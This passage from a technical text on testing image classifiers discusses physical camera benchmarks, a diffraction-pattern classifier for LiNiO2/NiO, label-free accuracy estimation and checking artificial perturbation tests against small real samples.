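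Tests with a real camera can have artefacts of their own. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the pictures from ImageNet-ES Diverse, printed them again and photographed them in four ways. They changed only the size of the print and the zoom. The table shows accuracy with automatic exposure, averaged over 12 versions of common classifiers:

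| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% |
| Published photographs of the same 20 pictures | 28.4% |

Changing only print size and zoom shifted accuracy by 34 points. The published photographs were darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues used a different camera and different lighting, so they can't tell which difference explains the 28.4%.

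One of the original conclusions also changed. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* proposed a method called Lens, which picks the exposure that makes the classifier most confident. Lens got 49.0% on the published photographs of these 20 pictures, far ahead of automatic exposure, but was 0.6 to 1.6 points behind it in all four new set-ups. Twenty pictures are too few to settle how good Lens is, but they show that the result depends on the set-up.

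A tester who uses prints or a screen needs to photograph every picture in good light at a suitable exposure, as the equivalent of a zero-severity control. If accuracy on these control photographs is far below accuracy on the original files, the printing and framing are causing errors. Only any further drop in accuracy below the control measures the effect of the light or the camera settings.

### A diffraction classifier that passed its artificial tests

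*LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheunert, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on both artificial disturbances and real measurements, and found a weakness on the real images that had not shown up on the artificial ones. LiNiO2 is a positive electrode material for lithium-ion batteries. As it degrades, parts of it turn into NiO, which reduces the battery's capacity. To map the two materials, an electron microscope scans a narrow beam across a sample and records a diffraction pattern, an arrangement of bright spots, at every point. The classifiers sort each pattern into LiNiO2, NiO, amorphous material (which has no regular crystal structure) or vacuum.

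The team trained five networks on about 3.7 million simulated patterns with random noise, a diffuse glow, cropping, clipped brightness and some smoothing. The networks were an ordinary convolutional network, a vision transformer, two hybrids of these and a Swin transformer, which combines information over gradually larger areas. On a sample of the training patterns, the convolutional network and the Swin transformer were right more than 97% of the time for every class. The vision transformer got about 80% of the two crystal classes right.

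In a harder test, Scheunert and colleagues simulated similar-looking LiNiO2 and NiO patterns at crystal orientations that the networks hadn't trained on. They sheared the patterns strongly and drew thin lines across them to imitate Kikuchi lines, which electrons scattered inside the crystal produce. The training images had included neither shearing nor lines, but the convolutional network and the Swin transformer still labelled 98% of these patterns correctly. In another test, the convolutional network correctly labelled LiNiO2 at every simulated orientation, however much the team cropped or shifted the patterns.

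On real samples, the networks had trouble telling vacuum from amorphous material in all three datasets. The team thinks the camera is the most likely cause. Its scintillator keeps glowing briefly after a bright pattern, so a faint image remains when the beam moves off the sample. Small errors in the flat-field correction, which should even out differences in sensitivity across the detector, also leave smooth patches of brightness. The preprocessing then takes the logarithm of the image, which amplifies both effects and makes vacuum look like the diffuse scattering of amorphous material. For example, if the central beam has 10,000 counts and the scaling is log(1 + x), an afterglow of 10 counts rises from 0.1% of the brightness range to 26%.

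The shear and the lines could not have revealed this problem because they disturb the spots, which separate one crystal from another, whereas vacuum and amorphous material differ mainly in the faint background. The hard patterns also came only from the two crystals, so the 98% does not cover the other two classes. A more relevant test would have added a small share of the previous scan point's pattern and a smooth, uneven background to simulated vacuum images before applying the logarithm. Slightly raising the background brightness of the real images reduced the confusion but made the networks worse at separating the crystals, so the team left the images uncorrected.

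The results for the crystals are harder to judge because there was little ground truth. The first sample was essentially pure LiNiO2, and the convolutional network found almost no NiO in it. That is good evidence that it produces few false positives, but a network that labelled all crystals as LiNiO2 would have done just as well. The second sample had a degraded edge, and every network except the pair described below labelled a thin layer there as NiO, as expected. But the position and thickness of the layer varied between networks. Other measurements showed that much of the edge was a mixture and that pure NiO was rare, so many points had no correct label and accuracy could not be calculated.

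For NiO, the team used a handful of selected patterns from places where crystals didn't overlap. The convolutional network got 60% of them right, the Swin transformer and one hybrid 80%, and the other hybrid and the plain transformer 100%. The convolutional network, one of the two best in the artificial tests, thus came last, and the worst network in those tests tied for first. Scheunert and colleagues attribute the plain transformer's perfect score to a bias towards NiO. All five results are multiples of 20%, so there may have been as few as five patterns. If so, the convolutional network got three right, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 23% to 88%. The sample is too small to establish a new ranking, but the results don't support the ranking from the artificial tests either.

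The team also trained two networks to predict crystal orientation, one for each material, and chose the material whose network gave the higher confidence. This method labelled about 88% of the simulated crystal patterns correctly, but on the pure LiNiO2 sample it mislabelled all the grain boundaries and many whole grains as NiO. The simulations contained no overlapping crystals, which are common at grain boundaries and may explain the errors.

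The simulation's cutoff for diffraction spots also affected performance on real images. To save computation, the software leaves out spots that lie too far from the ideal scattering condition, and the convolutional network relied on a few faint spots near this cutoff. After the team retrained the networks on images with varied cutoffs, they all classified every real NiO pattern correctly. But their maps of the degraded sample became noisy, and the convolutional network now labelled an entire grain as NiO. Shearing the original simulated patterns would not have uncovered this dependence, because they all shared the same cutoff.

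### Estimating accuracy without labels

Real images are often plentiful but labels for them are scarce, so researchers have tried to use artificial tests to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled ones. They typically create many perturbed test sets from labelled images, measure accuracy and some quantity that needs no labels on each set, and fit a line that predicts accuracy from that quantity. They then measure the same quantity on the real images and use the line to estimate accuracy.

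Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, used the ability to recognise rotation. They gave each network a second output that states whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Anyone can check these answers without labels by turning the images themselves. Over 500 artificial versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy on rotation and accuracy on the real task correlated at 0.977. The fitted line was

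classification accuracy = w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀

On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs, the line gave an estimate of 91.89%, but the true accuracy was 88.15%. The network therefore made nearly 50% more mistakes than estimated (11.9% instead of 8.1%). For another network, the typical error in the estimates across three real collections of photographs was 2.7 points.

The method doesn't suit a classifier that is already frozen, because the rotation output must be trained together with the rest of the network. It also needs objects that usually appear the same way up. Nanoparticles land on the film at any angle, so a network couldn't detect whether an image had been rotated.

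The owner of a frozen classifier can fit the same kind of line to its average confidence, since a severity sweep already supplies the data. Suppose the nanoparticle classifier has an accuracy of 96%, 88% and 72% on three perturbed sets where its average confidence is 95%, 90% and 80%. The points lie on the line

accuracy = 1.6 × confidence − 56

with both in per cent. If average confidence on the unlabelled real images is 85%, the estimate is 80%. This corrects for overconfidence, but only if the real images disturb confidence and accuracy in the same proportion as the artificial ones did. It would fail on the earlier example of inverted brightness, where confidence stays the same while most answers become wrong.

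Estimating accuracy by counting images above a fixed confidence threshold is no safer if the threshold is arbitrary. Deng and colleagues found that moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 changed the typical error of the estimate by 5.4 points. Different image collections also needed different thresholds, and the right one can't be identified without labels.

Newer methods use more of the classifier's output. *ALSA* (2025) uses the class scores before softmax, because softmax discards their overall level. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also measures how widely the predictions spread over the classes, which should help detect a classifier that labels almost everything a rod. Like the entropy of the answers, this measure can give a false alarm when the mix of real objects changes.

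Another possible signal is how far an image lies from the training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared measured radar images of vehicles with simulated ones. In two of the networks, between 18% and 30% of the measured images counted as outliers, at a threshold meant to flag about 1% of familiar images. The networks still classified the measured images very well on average. Outliers are therefore good candidates for a person to check, but the share of outliers isn't an error rate.

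Generated images can at least show, without labels, whether a classifier reacts to something it should ignore. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) made 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages, and counted how often the diagnosis changed. In a test across two hospital datasets, it changed 14.3% of the time for an ordinary classifier and 17.4% for one deliberately trained to associate disease with old age. The rate was correctly higher for the biased classifier, but the ordinary classifier's high rate could reflect real sensitivity or flaws in the generated images. The team recommends using such measures to supplement, not replace, tests on external data.

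### Checking a sweep against a small real sample

A few hundred labelled real images are usually enough to show whether an artificial test is badly wrong. The comparison works best when the same objects appear under both conditions. The nanoparticle laboratory could image 200 particles with the weak beam and then with the strong one, which might damage them. The strong-beam images would provide both reliable labels and the clean images for the artificial test. The tester should write down the accuracy that the artificial test predicts before running the classifier on the weak-beam images.

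Suppose the classifier gets 176 of the 200 artificial images right (88%) and 160 of the real ones (80%):

| | Right on real image | Wrong on real image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on artificial image | 156 | 20 |
| Wrong on artificial image | 4 | 20 |

The formula for paired results from the severity sweep gives a difference of 8.0 ± 4.7 points, so the artificial test is too easy. With only 50 particles and the same proportions, the difference would be 8 ± 9 points, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether the test was too easy.

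The 20 particles in the upper right corner are the most useful, because the classifier failed on them due to something that the real images contain and the artificial ones lack. If most of them lie near the edge of the frame, the illumination may be uneven. If most follow a very bright image, the camera may have an afterglow. The tester can add the suspected effect to the simulation and try again, but needs new particles for the final check because the first set was used to build the test.

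The sample has to include the kinds of images the classifier will receive in use. A random selection from several sessions is better than a set of well-separated particles chosen because they were easy to label. The sample should also contain every class, including uninteresting ones such as empty film, since vacuum was the class that caused trouble in the diffraction study.

A hospital usually can't scan the same patients twice, so its real and artificial images will show different people. It then has to allow for a different mix of classes. The tester takes the accuracy A_k for each class k in the artificial test and weights it by that class's share in the real sample:

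predicted accuracy = Σ_k share_k × A_k

The mix of classes can greatly change the expected accuracy. At 15 degrees of shear, the nanoparticle classifier got 97% of rods, 96% of spheres and 41% of cubes right, which averages 78% when the classes are equally common. In a real sample with 45% rods, 45% spheres and 10% cubes, the same classifier should get 91%. If it got 85% on that sample, a tester who compared this with the unweighted 78% would conclude that the artificial test had been too severe, although it had been too easy.

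The laboratory should ideally repeat the check at two or more real severities, such as half and a tenth of the usual dose. If the artificial curve passes close to the real results, the laboratory can reasonably use it for the doses in between. It should collect more real images before using the curve for any lower dose. If the curve still doesn't match the real results after corrections, the real sample is the better guide. In the example above, 160 correct answers out of 200 give a 95% interval of 74% to 85%, which already rules out meeting a 90% requirement.
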